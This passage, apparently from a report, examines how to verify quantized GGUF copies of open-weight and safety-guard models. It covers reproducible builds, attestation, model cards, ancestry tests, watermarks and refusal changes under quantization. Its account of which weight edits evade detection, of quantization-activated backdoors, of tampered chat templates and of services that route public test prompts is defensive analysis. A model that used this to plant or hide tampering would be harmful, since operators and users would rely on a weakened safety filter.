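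Liu and Tsai tested the effect by quantizing one 16-bit copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on both machines. Each build gave the same file ten times in a row, so the process isn't random. But three of the four quantization types they tried gave different files on the two machines. The exception was Q8_0, which doesn't search for a scale. With fusing off, the files matched for all four types.

For Q4_K_M, fusing changed 0.22% of the weights, most of them very slightly. The metadata stayed the same. In tests on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, the share of differing bytes grew with model size.

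Turning fusing off barely affected quality, raising perplexity by 0.06%, from 10.744 to 10.750. The standard error of the comparison was 0.005, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Liu and Tsai tested only one model, one quantization type and one collection of text, but there is little reason to expect a large effect elsewhere, since both files are valid roundings of the same weights.

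Other software has had this problem. 3GPP's *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour* reports that a program from the mobile-phone standards body stopped giving bit-exact results after version 14 of Apple's compiler began fusing floating-point operations by default. A contributor, Jouni Paulus, fixed it by adding `-ffp-contract=off`, the same compiler option that Liu and Tsai used.

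In July 2026 a developer proposed in pull request 25353 that llama.cpp's quantization code use this option by default. The proposal was still open in September. ggml-org's *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (2026) announced a major new version on 13 November, but it is unclear whether that version includes the change. Anyone with an ARM Mac and a PC could find out by quantizing the same file on both with standard builds and comparing the hashes.

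Adopting the option would make new files easier to rebuild but wouldn't change existing ones. The developer who proposed it also maintains ggufpacker, a tool that records a conversion's inputs and checks that different machines produce the same file. According to Liu and Tsai, ggufpacker can confirm files built with the option. For most older k-quant files, it has to store a correction alongside the recipe and can't certify an exact match.

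### The comparison with Debian

Users of ordinary software have a similar problem, because they usually install programs that someone else compiled and can't easily tell whether the compiled program matches the public source code. The reproducible-builds movement tries to make compilation repeatable, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. After about ten years of work, continuous tests now reproduce more than 96% of the packages for x86 machines in one release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux.

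The 96% for Debian and the 0% for GGUF files aren't comparable. Debian's figure counts successful rebuilds, while the census figure counts only files whose publishers recorded the build environment. A fair comparison would require trying to rebuild all 198 files.

The technical problem also differs, because the variation in a quantized model is in the weights themselves. Much of the variation in compiled programs comes from details such as dates, folder names and the order of files, which a build tool can standardise without affecting the program. For a quantized model, either the tool has to produce the same weights in any environment, for instance by turning fusing off, or the publisher has to record the environment it used. Debian records each package's build environment in a small file.

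Some model developers publish part of what a rebuilder needs. IBM converts its own Granite models using workflow files that are public on GitHub, and it names the llama.cpp build it used for version 4.2. This gives a rebuilder much more information than a model card that lists only "Q4_K_M".

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a list of all five inputs. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. Users would look up their file in the log. As long as the conversion gives the same result in every rebuilder's environment, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false file.

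The log is the important part for small users. Quantization runs on an ordinary processor, so the homework company could probably repeat Wicket's conversion without the hardware needed to run the original. But it would then have its own 4-bit file, made from the laboratory's weights, and would no longer need the volunteer's, whether or not the two matched. Re-derivation is mainly useful when a few people do it on behalf of many others.

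### Files that almost match

A rebuilder who can't reproduce the environment will get a file that differs slightly from the volunteer's, and might be tempted to accept the difference. The statistical test that missed Liu and Tsai's targeted edit was one of three they tried. Two measured the share of weights that had moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations, one in each tensor and the other across the whole model. The third measured the largest single change.

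The tests have to allow for whatever differences occur between untampered builds, and an attacker can hide changes within that allowance. Across the pairs of environments that Liu and Tsai compared, the share of weights above the limit ranged from 0.018% to 0.19%. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, assuming the rebuilder doesn't know which environment the converter used.

| Change to the 4-bit file | Effect on the model | Do the tests catch it? |
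|---|---|---|
| One-step changes to just under 0.2% of codes, chosen at random (about 2 million) | Not measured | No |
| One-step changes to the 4.7 million weights with the smallest steps | Not measured, but small in total | No |
| All scales 0.5% larger | Perplexity rises by 0.29% | No |
| All scales 1% larger | Perplexity rises by 0.98% | Borderline |
| All scales 2% larger | Model becomes useless | Yes |
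| One code moved as far as possible | Not measured | Yes |
| Small changes to one token's row | Some answers change | No |

The tests work reasonably well for most of these edits, since changes large enough to ruin a model are also large enough to detect. The serious failure is the targeted edit in the last row, which passed all three tests. An attacker who wants a particular wrong verdict from Wicket would choose this kind of edit over two million random ones.

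This also counts against a proposed standard that a contributor has submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft would record an error tolerance for each layer of a quantized model. Liu and Tsai point out that a small targeted edit can stay within such a tolerance.

### Checking only part of a file

A rebuilder could save time by repeating the conversion for a random sample of the file. Suppose a file has N parts, an attacker has altered m of them, and the rebuilder checks k. The chance of finding at least one altered part is:

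P = 1 − (N − m choose k) / (N choose k)

If the attacker altered only one part, this simplifies to k/N. A rebuilder who checks 33 of 335 tensors has about a 10% chance of finding a single altered one. To reach 95%, they would have to check 319, and checking all 335 would take little more work.

Checking smaller parts helps if the attacker changed many of them. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million super-blocks of 256 weights each. If 100 are altered, a sample of roughly 810,000, or 3%, gives a 95% chance of finding one. But a careful attacker needs to change far fewer. The row that Liu and Tsai edited in Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 weights, which fit in six super-blocks. A rebuilder would have to check about 39% of the file for the same 95% chance of finding one of those.

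Sampling also doesn't save much downloading. The rebuilder has to check that the source weights for each sampled block are genuine. If the laboratory published only an ordinary hash of each file, this means downloading the whole source, about 14 gigabytes for the 7-billion-weight model. The converter would also have to supply 0.2 to 0.65 gigabytes of extra hashes to prove that the sampled blocks belong to the finished file. Liu and Tsai recommend rebuilding everything whenever an exact match is possible, which seems right.

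### Attacks that an exact match doesn't reveal

Rebuilding a converted file only shows that the converter applied the stated process to the stated inputs. It can't reveal the quantization-activated attack by Egashira and colleagues, because the source weights are already malicious. Honest rebuilders would reproduce the same file and fill the public log with matches.

The volunteer normally also makes the 16-bit file, so a rebuilder who starts from that file will miss any change made before quantization. Starting from the laboratory's safetensors files avoids this problem. A dishonest volunteer might also choose an importance matrix that makes the model less accurate on certain kinds of message. The signed list would show which matrix they used, but not whether it was a reasonable choice.

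The chat template is a simpler place to hide something. Liu and Tsai took the template and other metadata directly from the published files and compared only the weights. They had good reason to leave the metadata out of the comparison, because the quantizer records the importance matrix's location on the converter's computer there, which would make two files converted honestly differ. But a copy of Wicket with a hazard category missing from its template would still match perfectly, as would a file with a program hidden after the last tensor, like those in Mir2k's models. A rebuilder also has to compare the template with the laboratory's and check where the file ends.

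### Hardware attestation

When nobody can reproduce a conversion exactly, the volunteer could run the quantizer in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps other software on the machine from interfering with a program. The environment can sign a statement, called an attestation, of which program ran and on which inputs. The volunteer would publish the attestation with the file, and users could check it without repeating the conversion.

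This could help with quantization methods that run on graphics cards, such as GPTQ and AWQ. Liu and Tsai didn't test those methods, but they suspect some don't give the same result on every machine.

Users would have to trust more than they do with re-derivation. Liu and Tsai list three assumptions:

- The hardware really does isolate the program.
- Nobody can forge the statement, and it accurately describes the program and settings that ran.
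- Someone has examined the quantization program and found it acceptable.

The third is easy to overlook. An attestation can prove that a particular program converted Wicket, but it is just as valid if that program has a backdoor or a bug. The first two mostly mean trusting the company that makes the processor, but with re-derivation, a suspicious user can repeat the work on a different company's hardware.

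Liu and Tsai treat attestation as a fallback and leave its design to future work. Attestation also can't detect malicious source weights, because converting them with an approved program would still produce a valid attestation. The volunteer has to use the protected hardware during the original conversion, so attestation can't help with the 4-bit copies already on the hubs.

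## Model cards, lineage records and tests of ancestry

An operator who can't rebuild a copy has to rely on what its uploader wrote about it or on tests that compare it with the supposed original. Most of what uploaders write is on the model card. According to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, publishers don't have to write a card, and those who do can leave out any section.

### The base-model tag

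The most useful line on the card for someone using a copy is probably the base_model tag, where the uploader names the model or models that the copy derives from. Hugging Face displays the base model on the copy's page and labels the copy as a fine-tune, an adapter (a small add-on to the weights), a merge or a quantized version. The site infers this label unless the uploader sets it.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that nobody verifies the `base_model` tag, and cite an earlier count in which more than 60% of models on Hugging Face named no parent. A missing tag is usually an oversight. In 2024 julien-c, a Hugging Face employee, proposed adding it to one of bartowski's conversions (*[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*), and bartowski agreed to include it in future. Another employee, davanstrien, proposed adding the tag to a model from NVIDIA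 (*Add base model metadata*).

When the tag is missing, the rest of the model card can sometimes identify the parent model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) listed the model names in the card text of 2,055 test cases whose tags had been removed, and the correct parent was among them 54.3% of the time. The configuration file may also name the model that training started from, but *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats both this field and the tag as unverified candidates. People often fill in configuration files by hand, and software can write a reference there that matches no public repository.

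### How complete and accurate cards are

In October 2022, 42.8% of the 74,970 repositories on Hugging Face had a model card, according to *What's documented in AI?* (2024). The repositories with cards received 90.5% of downloads.

Many model cards are nearly empty. Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, examined 500 models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four annotators checked each card for 39 items. About 68% of the models had no information on training data, 74% had none on evaluation and 96% had none on bias, risks and limitations. For 23%, the output labels were too ambiguous for the annotators to tell which sentiment each stood for. A guard model with that fault would be useless until someone worked out which label meant "unsafe".

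Other surveys found fuller cards. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90% of 100 cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, and roughly 60% covered uses the model isn't meant for. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. Kadasi and colleagues took the 500 most downloaded of 1,207 sentiment models, but the top 100 accounted for over 99.99% of all downloads, so most of their sample had hardly any users. More popular models also tended to have fuller cards. A stranger's conversion of a specialised guard model is likely to have a sparse card, like the less popular models in these surveys.

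Kadasi and colleagues also tested the models, and about 88% of those they could compare scored lower than the figures on their cards. Hardly any card named the dataset behind its score, so the researchers used similar public datasets. Models often do worse on unfamiliar data, so a model could score lower even if the figure on its card was accurate. The evidence is therefore too weak to support the summary's claim that about 88% of authors overstate performance. About 60% of the cards gave no scores, which left at most 200 models for the comparison.

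The results are still a useful warning to operators that even an honest score on a card may be a poor guide to how the model will do on their own messages. On 1,000 newly labelled Reddit comments, the models' average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.41, compared with an average of 0.74 on the cards. Some of this gap may come from the labels, since the human annotators agreed with one another only moderately.

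### What a card for a converted copy should contain

Kadasi and colleagues use the model card of distilgpt2, a small language model, as their example of a good one. It describes the training data and procedure in full, though it omits the training settings. The card for philschmid's distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiment is much poorer. It lists the settings but doesn't describe the training procedure, and it names the dataset only in the general description.

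Even distilgpt2's card would be inadequate on a converted copy, because it describes only the original. The uploader has to add what happened afterwards:

| Information | What a user could do with it |
|---|---|
| Source repository, commit and file hashes | Find the exact original |
| Hash of the finished file | Recognise copies on other hubs |
| Program versions and build settings | Repeat the conversion |
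| Quantization type of each tensor | See what a label such as Q4_K_M meant for this file |
| Calibration text and importance matrix, or a note that there was none | Repeat the conversion and spot risky low-bit files |
| Changes to the template, tokenizer or configuration | Compare them with the developer's versions |
| Tests run on the finished file, with the original's results | Judge what the conversion cost |

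The card of the 2-bit Kimi-K3 conversion comes fairly close. QuantFactory's one-line account of its Qwen3Guard conversion doesn't, though the original model's test results below it may make the card look more complete. An uploader can also easily copy a good card, as the makers of the fake Privacy Filter did.

### Machine-readable records

Software can't easily check a paragraph of prose, so some organisations keep structured lists of the components in a product. Two common formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe AI models. An entry can include a file's hash, which ties it to one exact file, but its account of where the model came from is only a statement by whoever wrote the list. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, criticises both formats for recording lineage without cryptographic verification.

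Sharif's alternative is a chain of signed records covering the training data, the weights, any quantization, the deployment and each output. Every record contains the hash of the one before it, so replacing an earlier record breaks the chain. Sharif submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual draft on 31 March 2026, and it expired on 2 October.

For a converted copy, the quantization record matters most. Its main fields differ in how much a user can check:

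| Field | What the user can check |
|---|---|
| Hash of the source weights | Whether they match the developer's weights |
| Hash of the quantized file | Whether it matches the download |
| Rounding errors in each layer | Whether they are correct, given both sets of weights |
| Name and hash of the quantization program | Which program the signer named, but not whether it ran |
| Signature | Which key signed the record |

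The two file hashes don't show that one file came from the other. A dishonest converter could sign a record containing Wicket's real source hash and the hash of an altered copy. The rounding errors would expose a crude alteration, but not Liu and Tsai's targeted edit or the quantization-activated attack by Egashira and colleagues, which Sharif cites as a reason for the proposal.

The record has no field for the importance matrix or the compiler settings, so it wouldn't contain enough information to repeat many conversions. In the earlier record for full-precision models, the hash covers only the weights, so someone could change a chat template stored in a separate file and the hash would still match.

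Other fields are declarations that users have to take on trust. The training-data record includes a statement that all the data is licensed and a count of the documents flagged as poisoned. The signature shows only who made these statements. The record also contains a single hash computed from all the listed training documents. A developer can later use it to prove that a document was on the list, but not that the list was used to train the model.

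### Comparing weights

Users can also test a claim of descent by comparing the model's weights with those of its claimed parent. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights still resemble its parent's. Two models trained from separate random starting weights don't show this resemblance, even if they have the same design.

A simple measure is cosine similarity, where x and y are lists of weights from the same positions in two models:

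similarity = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

The similarity measure is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, combines it with three other measures. The tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion weights, always from the same positions, and takes about two minutes without a graphics card. In a test on real models, it identified the right parent for all 13 descendants and gave no false alarms in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. With so few comparisons, the actual false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%.

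Quantization barely affects the result. A Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 with its original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

Direct comparison of weights is less reliable after long fine-tuning. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports clear drops in weight similarity for some fine-tuned models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses a more sensitive method. A network's hidden units (its internal components) can be shuffled along with their connections without changing the outputs, so their order is arbitrary. The researchers match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 to match unit 2, and so on, whereas the matches between unrelated models fall in random order.

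The test gives an exact probability that unrelated models would match so closely by chance. Among 210 pairs of models with the Llama 2 design, it found all 69 related pairs, even though one of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after being copied from its parent. An adversary can defeat the test by shuffling a model's units, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version that realigns them first. This version doesn't give exact probabilities, but it still separated related from unrelated models in their experiments.

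Merging combines the weights of several models, usually as something close to a weighted average:

merged weights ≈ α₁ × model 1 + α₂ × model 2 + …, where the α's add up to 1

Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate these shares from their samples. For Monarch-7B, whose author published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The user has to supply the list of possible parents, and the estimates mean little if a true parent is missing.

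### Fingerprints in the answers

When a model is available only through a website or an app, a tester has to look for signs of ancestry in its answers. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use multiple-choice questions that the original model confidently gets wrong. They keep 40 for which an unrelated model rarely picks the same wrong answer, then ask the suspect each one with its options in four different orders:

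score = answers that match the original's / 160

One method for testing ancestry was evaluated on 770 pairs of models, including fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled ones. (A distilled model learns from another model's outputs, so comparing weights can't reveal the connection.) With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms, the method found 87.8% of related pairs, while the best of four older methods found 19.4%.

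Much of that gap comes from how the testers formatted the prompts. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model plain text without a chat template, the best older method found 81.6% and theirs found 89.8%. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced one of the older methods, also reported much better results for it. In that paper's tests, the method found 80–90% of related models, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. An error rate measured in one setup is therefore a poor guide to another. Zhang and colleagues' test would also be a poor fit for Wicket, because a guard trained to output "safe" or "unsafe" may not answer multiple-choice questions.

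Developers can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt, in effect a harmless backdoor. Studies disagree about how well these fingerprints survive changes to the model. *DNF* (2026) reports that an older method called Instructional Fingerprinting still worked every time after two further rounds of fine-tuning. *KinGuard* (2026) found a version of it unreliable after fine-tuning and quickly erased by merging the model with others, and *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) also rates it less robust than the paper's own method. Each of these papers introduces a competing method, so independent tests would be valuable.

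Merging doesn't defeat every output test. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports that its method perfectly separated related from unrelated models at every merge ratio tried on one small Qwen model, while an older method did no better than chance. Quantization can also make fingerprints harder to match. *SIF* (2026) reports that 89% of fingerprints matched at 8 bits but only 49% at 4 bits for a model that handles images and text.

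### Watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's writing. In one common design, a secret key marks a quarter of the vocabulary at each step, and the model picks marked words slightly more often than it otherwise would. A detector with the key counts the marked words. Users of an open-weight model control how it picks words, so the developer has to train the pattern into the weights.

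Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested how well such watermarks survive in Llama 2 7B. The table shows the share of watermarked texts detected with the detector set to a 5% false-alarm rate. The model learned the KGW and KTH watermarks by imitation, while GaussMark adds a secret pattern of noise to some of the weights.

| Change to the model | KGW | KTH | GaussMark |
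|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| 4-bit quantization (GPTQ) | 99% | 78% | 96% |
| Equal merge with the unwatermarked original | 50% | 15% | 68% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 9% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of the same | 22% | 10% | 29% |

Casper and colleagues cite this study when they list quantization among the changes that can make watermarks undetectable, but in its results merging and fine-tuning damaged the watermarks, while quantization caused almost no loss.

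In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) train the watermark while repeatedly simulating a merge. With one merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points. Fine-tuning still cut detection from about 98% to between 15% and 40%, depending on the subject of the text.

Watermarks of this kind would be of little use for Wicket, because a one-word verdict is too short to carry a statistical pattern. Gloaguen and colleagues used 200-token passages. Developers don't seem to rely on provenance techniques for other models either. Casper and colleagues found no mention of them in the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families of 2025, though a developer could use one without reporting it.

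### A genuine descendant can still be altered

The homework company could compare its 4-bit file with Wicket's original weights and reject it if the two were unrelated. High similarity would show only that the file descends from Wicket. Researchers design ancestry tests to keep working after someone changes the model, so a backdoored copy should pass, and so should a copy with weights edited to favour "safe" verdicts. The tests also don't cover the chat template.

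Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can't reliably distinguish a light fine-tune from a plain conversion. It classified Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, as a quantized copy because its similarity to its parent was 0.9998. At 4 bits and below, the tool can also misclassify a quantized copy as a fine-tune, because rounding errors are about as large as the changes from light fine-tuning.

Liu and Tsai's targeted edit, which moved 1,536 weights by at most 0.1 standard deviations each, is much smaller still. The tool samples about 524,000 weights from each tensor. Even if one sample included every edited weight, the similarity would fall by only about 0.000015, while ordinary 4-bit rounding lowered it by 0.002 for Mistral-7B.

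These tests would be more useful to the laboratory if it withdrew Wicket and wanted to find the remaining copies, including altered ones and those with no base-model tag. It could compare Wicket with every plausible model of the same size. Mapping the ancestry of a whole hub is much harder. Casper and colleagues estimate that it would take millions of comparisons with current methods.

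## Testing whether a copied safety model still behaves as specified

Even a 4-bit file that was genuinely made from Wicket can allow messages that the original would have blocked. To check for this, the homework company has to run the file on test messages and compare its decisions with the laboratory's specification.

### What "as specified" means

A guard model's specification needs a label policy, which defines which messages count as unsafe, and a rule for turning the model's output into a verdict, such as a threshold on a score. The developer then measures the miss rate (the share of harmful messages that the guard passes) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless messages that it flags). Both rates can differ between languages.

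The table compares three released guards, based on the model cards from Meta and Qwen and on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*.

| | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen3Guard-Gen | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 14 hazard categories | 9 categories | The operator writes it |
| Verdict | Safe or unsafe | Safe, controversial or unsafe | Depends on the operator's policy |
| Languages | 8 | 119, including dialects | None listed |
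| Official quantized version | Yes, 8-bit | None listed | The release is already compressed |

The larger model must be compressed, although OpenAI's card doesn't describe how. The model's 117 billion weights would take 234 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but it fits on one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Safety models follow different policies on what is unsafe. Llama Guard 3, for example, has a category for specialised medical, legal or financial advice, which Qwen3Guard lacks. A test set labelled under one policy is therefore a poor test of a model that follows another. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.939 on Meta's own test of English answers, but averaged 0.707 on seven other English test sets in the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). A company that tested a copy on those seven sets could easily mistake this gap, which the original also has, for a fault in the copy.

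A chat model's specification is mainly a refusal rate on harmful requests, along with a low refusal rate on harmless ones. The original model's refusal rate on harmful requests may be well below 100%. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), five models at 16 bits refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of harmful medical requests. A copy of the model with the lowest rate is faithful if it also refuses about a tenth of them, even if that rate is too low for a hospital.

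### Guard models after quantization

Meta tested its 8-bit version of Llama Guard 3 against the original. The table converts its figures into error rates.

| Test | Misses, original | Misses, 8-bit | False alarms, original | False alarms, 8-bit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English prompts | 5.7% | 6.1% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Multilingual prompts | 10.1% | 10.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Tool-use prompts | 4.2% | 5.4% | 12.6% | 13.4% |
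| English answers | 6.9% | 7.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Multilingual answers | 19.5% | 21.5% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Tool-use answers | 11.6% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

The effect is "very small", as Meta says, but misses rose in all six tests, while false alarms fell in four. A slight shift of the scores towards "safe" would produce this pattern, and a slightly lower threshold might undo it. The F1 score doesn't show the increase in misses because it combines both kinds of error. On English prompts, it rose from 0.947 to 0.950 even though the 8-bit version missed more.

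Few measurements exist of safety models compressed to 4 bits. A volunteer's page, *Llama-Guard-3-1B-GGUF-INT8 (Optimized for Android)*, warns that the false alarm rate in German rises to about 14.5% in Meta's official 4-bit version of the smallest Llama Guard 3. That version still beat the uncompressed model in English and in five of eight other languages, so an operator who looked only at the average would miss the problem in German.

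Volunteers who convert safety models usually measure something other than whether the copies still detect unsafe messages. The account eaddario published 12 compressed versions of Llama Guard 3 8B with an unusually thorough model card, *Experimental layer-wise quantization of meta-llama/Llama-Guard-3-8B*. The card reports perplexity, the change in token probabilities, and scores on tests of science, common sense and general knowledge. On Wikipedia text, the main 4-bit file changed token probabilities by about 7 percentage points (root mean square), compared with 5 for an ordinary 4-bit conversion. The card doesn't show whether any of the files still labels a dangerous message "unsafe".

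An earlier card from the same account, *GGUF and "i-matrix" quantized versions of meta-llama/Llama-Guard-3-8B*, lists the same perplexity, to six decimal places, for a 5-bit and a 3-bit file. The identical figure is presumably a copying error, because another measure on the card differs by a factor of 17 between the two files.

Other volunteers compress guards much further. *Llama Guard 3 1B IMat GGUF* offers 1-bit types of a model with only a billion weights.

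### Refusals after quantization

Researchers have studied chat models more closely. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 45 compressed versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights to see whether copies that still write well also still refuse harmful requests. The table shows the largest change in refusals for each format, as judged by another language model, and how many copies failed the paper's overall safety check.

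| Format | Copies tested | Largest change in refusals | Copies rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 points | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 points | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 points | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 points | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 points | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 points | 3 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 56.8 points | 4 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 51.4 points | 5 |

In nine copies, refusals fell by at least 10 points on the paper's direct measure, while writing quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the original's. Someone who checked only quality would have approved all nine. Seven were quantized with AWQ or GPTQ.

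Rounding may not fully explain why Q4_K_M differs so much from the two other 4-bit methods. In the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, refusals fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8.5. Compression has no obvious way to improve a model's writing that much, so something else, such as the prompt format, may also have differed.

The method of counting refusals also matters. For one Mistral copy, a search for typical refusal phrases and the judge model gave refusal rates 65 points apart. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) shows one way such a gap can arise. The Yi model's tokenizer sometimes adds stray spaces, turning "I cannot" into "I can not", so a simple phrase search misses the refusal. Kadadekar had a second judge model relabel 11,470 answers, but no human checked the labels. The two judges agreed on about 90% of the answers, and the second judge's labels didn't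 change the verdict on any of the worst copies.

Kadadekar also noticed that copies which had stopped refusing some requests tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. A quick screen based on this flagged every bad copy, but Kadadekar had tuned it on the same copies.

Other studies found smaller effects. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3% of harmful medical requests at 16 bits and 30.7% at 4 bits, although it kept its medical knowledge better than the other models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) used English jailbreak prompts. Gemma 7B answered 92.9% of them safely at full precision and 92.4% to 93.7% under four quantization methods, including AWQ and GPTQ. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of safe answers fell from 83.3% to 80.6% with AWQ, a drop no larger than the ordinary variation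 between runs.

A fifth method, SmoothQuant, made 99.8% of Gemma's outputs invalid. None were unsafe, so this copy would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only unsafe answers.

Quantization can also make a model refuse more. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes strengthened refusals, and moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. If the homework company's guard became too strict, it would block ordinary questions about biology or history.

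Individual answers change even when average accuracy stays the same. In *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 77.3% at 16 bits and 77.1% at Q4_K, but 2.7% of its answers flipped. At Q2_K, accuracy fell by less than 3 points, but 10.7% of answers flipped. A copied guard model can therefore have the same miss rate as the original but miss different messages.

These results suggest that GGUF copies with 5 or more bits usually keep a model's refusals and that 2-bit copies often don't. Most 4-bit copies are probably fine, but there are enough exceptions that each one needs its own test. Almost all of this evidence comes from chat models, and a guard model's one-word verdicts could be either more or less robust to quantization.

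### Faults that leave the weights intact

A guard model's results can depend heavily on the software around it, even when the weights are unchanged. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which the software treats as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. On ToxicChat, a public test, the 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 68.9 out of 100 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another public test, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Choosing the wrong mode could therefore lower the score more than most quantization does.

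The technical report's average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the score from whichever mode did better on each test. Either mode alone averages about 86. A company that tested a perfect copy in only one mode would get a score about 4 points below the published figure.

The operator decides what happens when Qwen's sample code finds no label in the safety model's reply. If the operator's program treats a missing label as "safe", it lets through every message that gets a garbled reply, so a test should count garbled replies separately.

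OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard works correctly only with its own message format, called harmony. Replacing that format when converting the model would break it even if the weights stayed the same. The operator can also set how long the model reasons before it answers, so comparing the copy with the original is of little use unless both use the same setting.

Libraries that wrap several guards in one interface make their own changes. Mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a wrapper that appends an instruction to the operator's policy so that each reply ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". Mozilla.ai's wrapper for *Llama Guard* returns a verdict but no score, so an operator cannot set the threshold that Meta describes.

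Some changes in a model's behavior come from the program that runs it, which can compress the KV cache (the model's working memory of the conversation so far). *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* examines how this compression affects refusals. Two people with identical files could get different results if only one of them turned compression on.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, reports in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that a significant portion of complaints about poor results from its open-weight models came from wrong decoding parameters, the settings that control how a model picks each token. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer who ran Kimi K2's published weights in vLLM described the first results as "broken", although Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 tool calls (requests to use other software) without a formatting error.

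### Comparing a copy with the original

The simplest way to compare a copy with the original is to give both the same fixed set of prompts. K2 Vendor Verifier does this for companies that run Kimi K2 for customers. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a version that sends 2,000 prompts to a company's service and checks whether it calls tools in the same cases as Moonshot's service. This version reports agreement as an F1 score and also checks the format of each call.

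A laboratory could do the same for a guard by publishing a set of messages with the original's label for each. The homework company could then test its 4-bit copy without a machine large enough to run the original. For long answers, exact matching fails even when the model is the right one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several services that host open-weight models, with randomness turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copy. Guards are easier to test this way because only the label has to match.

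Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest service can recognise public test prompts and send only those to the real model. An altered chat template could do something similar inside a single file, so the company should also write some of its own test messages and keep them private.

Token probabilities contain more information than labels. llama.cpp includes a tool that records the 16-bit model's scores for a text and then calculates how far a quantized copy departs from them. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a guard has only two possible answers, the original gives "unsafe" the probability p and the copy gives it q, the divergence is:

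KL = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The KL divergence between the original's probability and the copy's is 0 when the two are equal, but a larger divergence doesn't always mean a worse error. With a threshold of 0.5, a move from 0.98 to 0.94 leaves the verdict unchanged but has a divergence of 0.019, while a move from 0.52 to 0.48 reverses the verdict and has a divergence of only 0.003. Average divergence is a good general warning, but a company testing a copy should also count how many verdicts change at the threshold it uses.

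The results also depend on the test text. In *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, localbench warns that quantized copies score much better on the short Wikipedia passages usually used for testing than on long, realistic inputs. Results may differ again for a safety model that screens children's messages.

When a tester can see only a model's text, model equality testing is an option. The tester collects many answers from both models to the same prompts, with some randomness turned on. A simple way to measure how similar two answers are is to count the positions where they have the same token. The test then calculates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

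MMD² = average similarity within model A's answers + average similarity within model B's answers − 2 × average similarity between A's and B's answers

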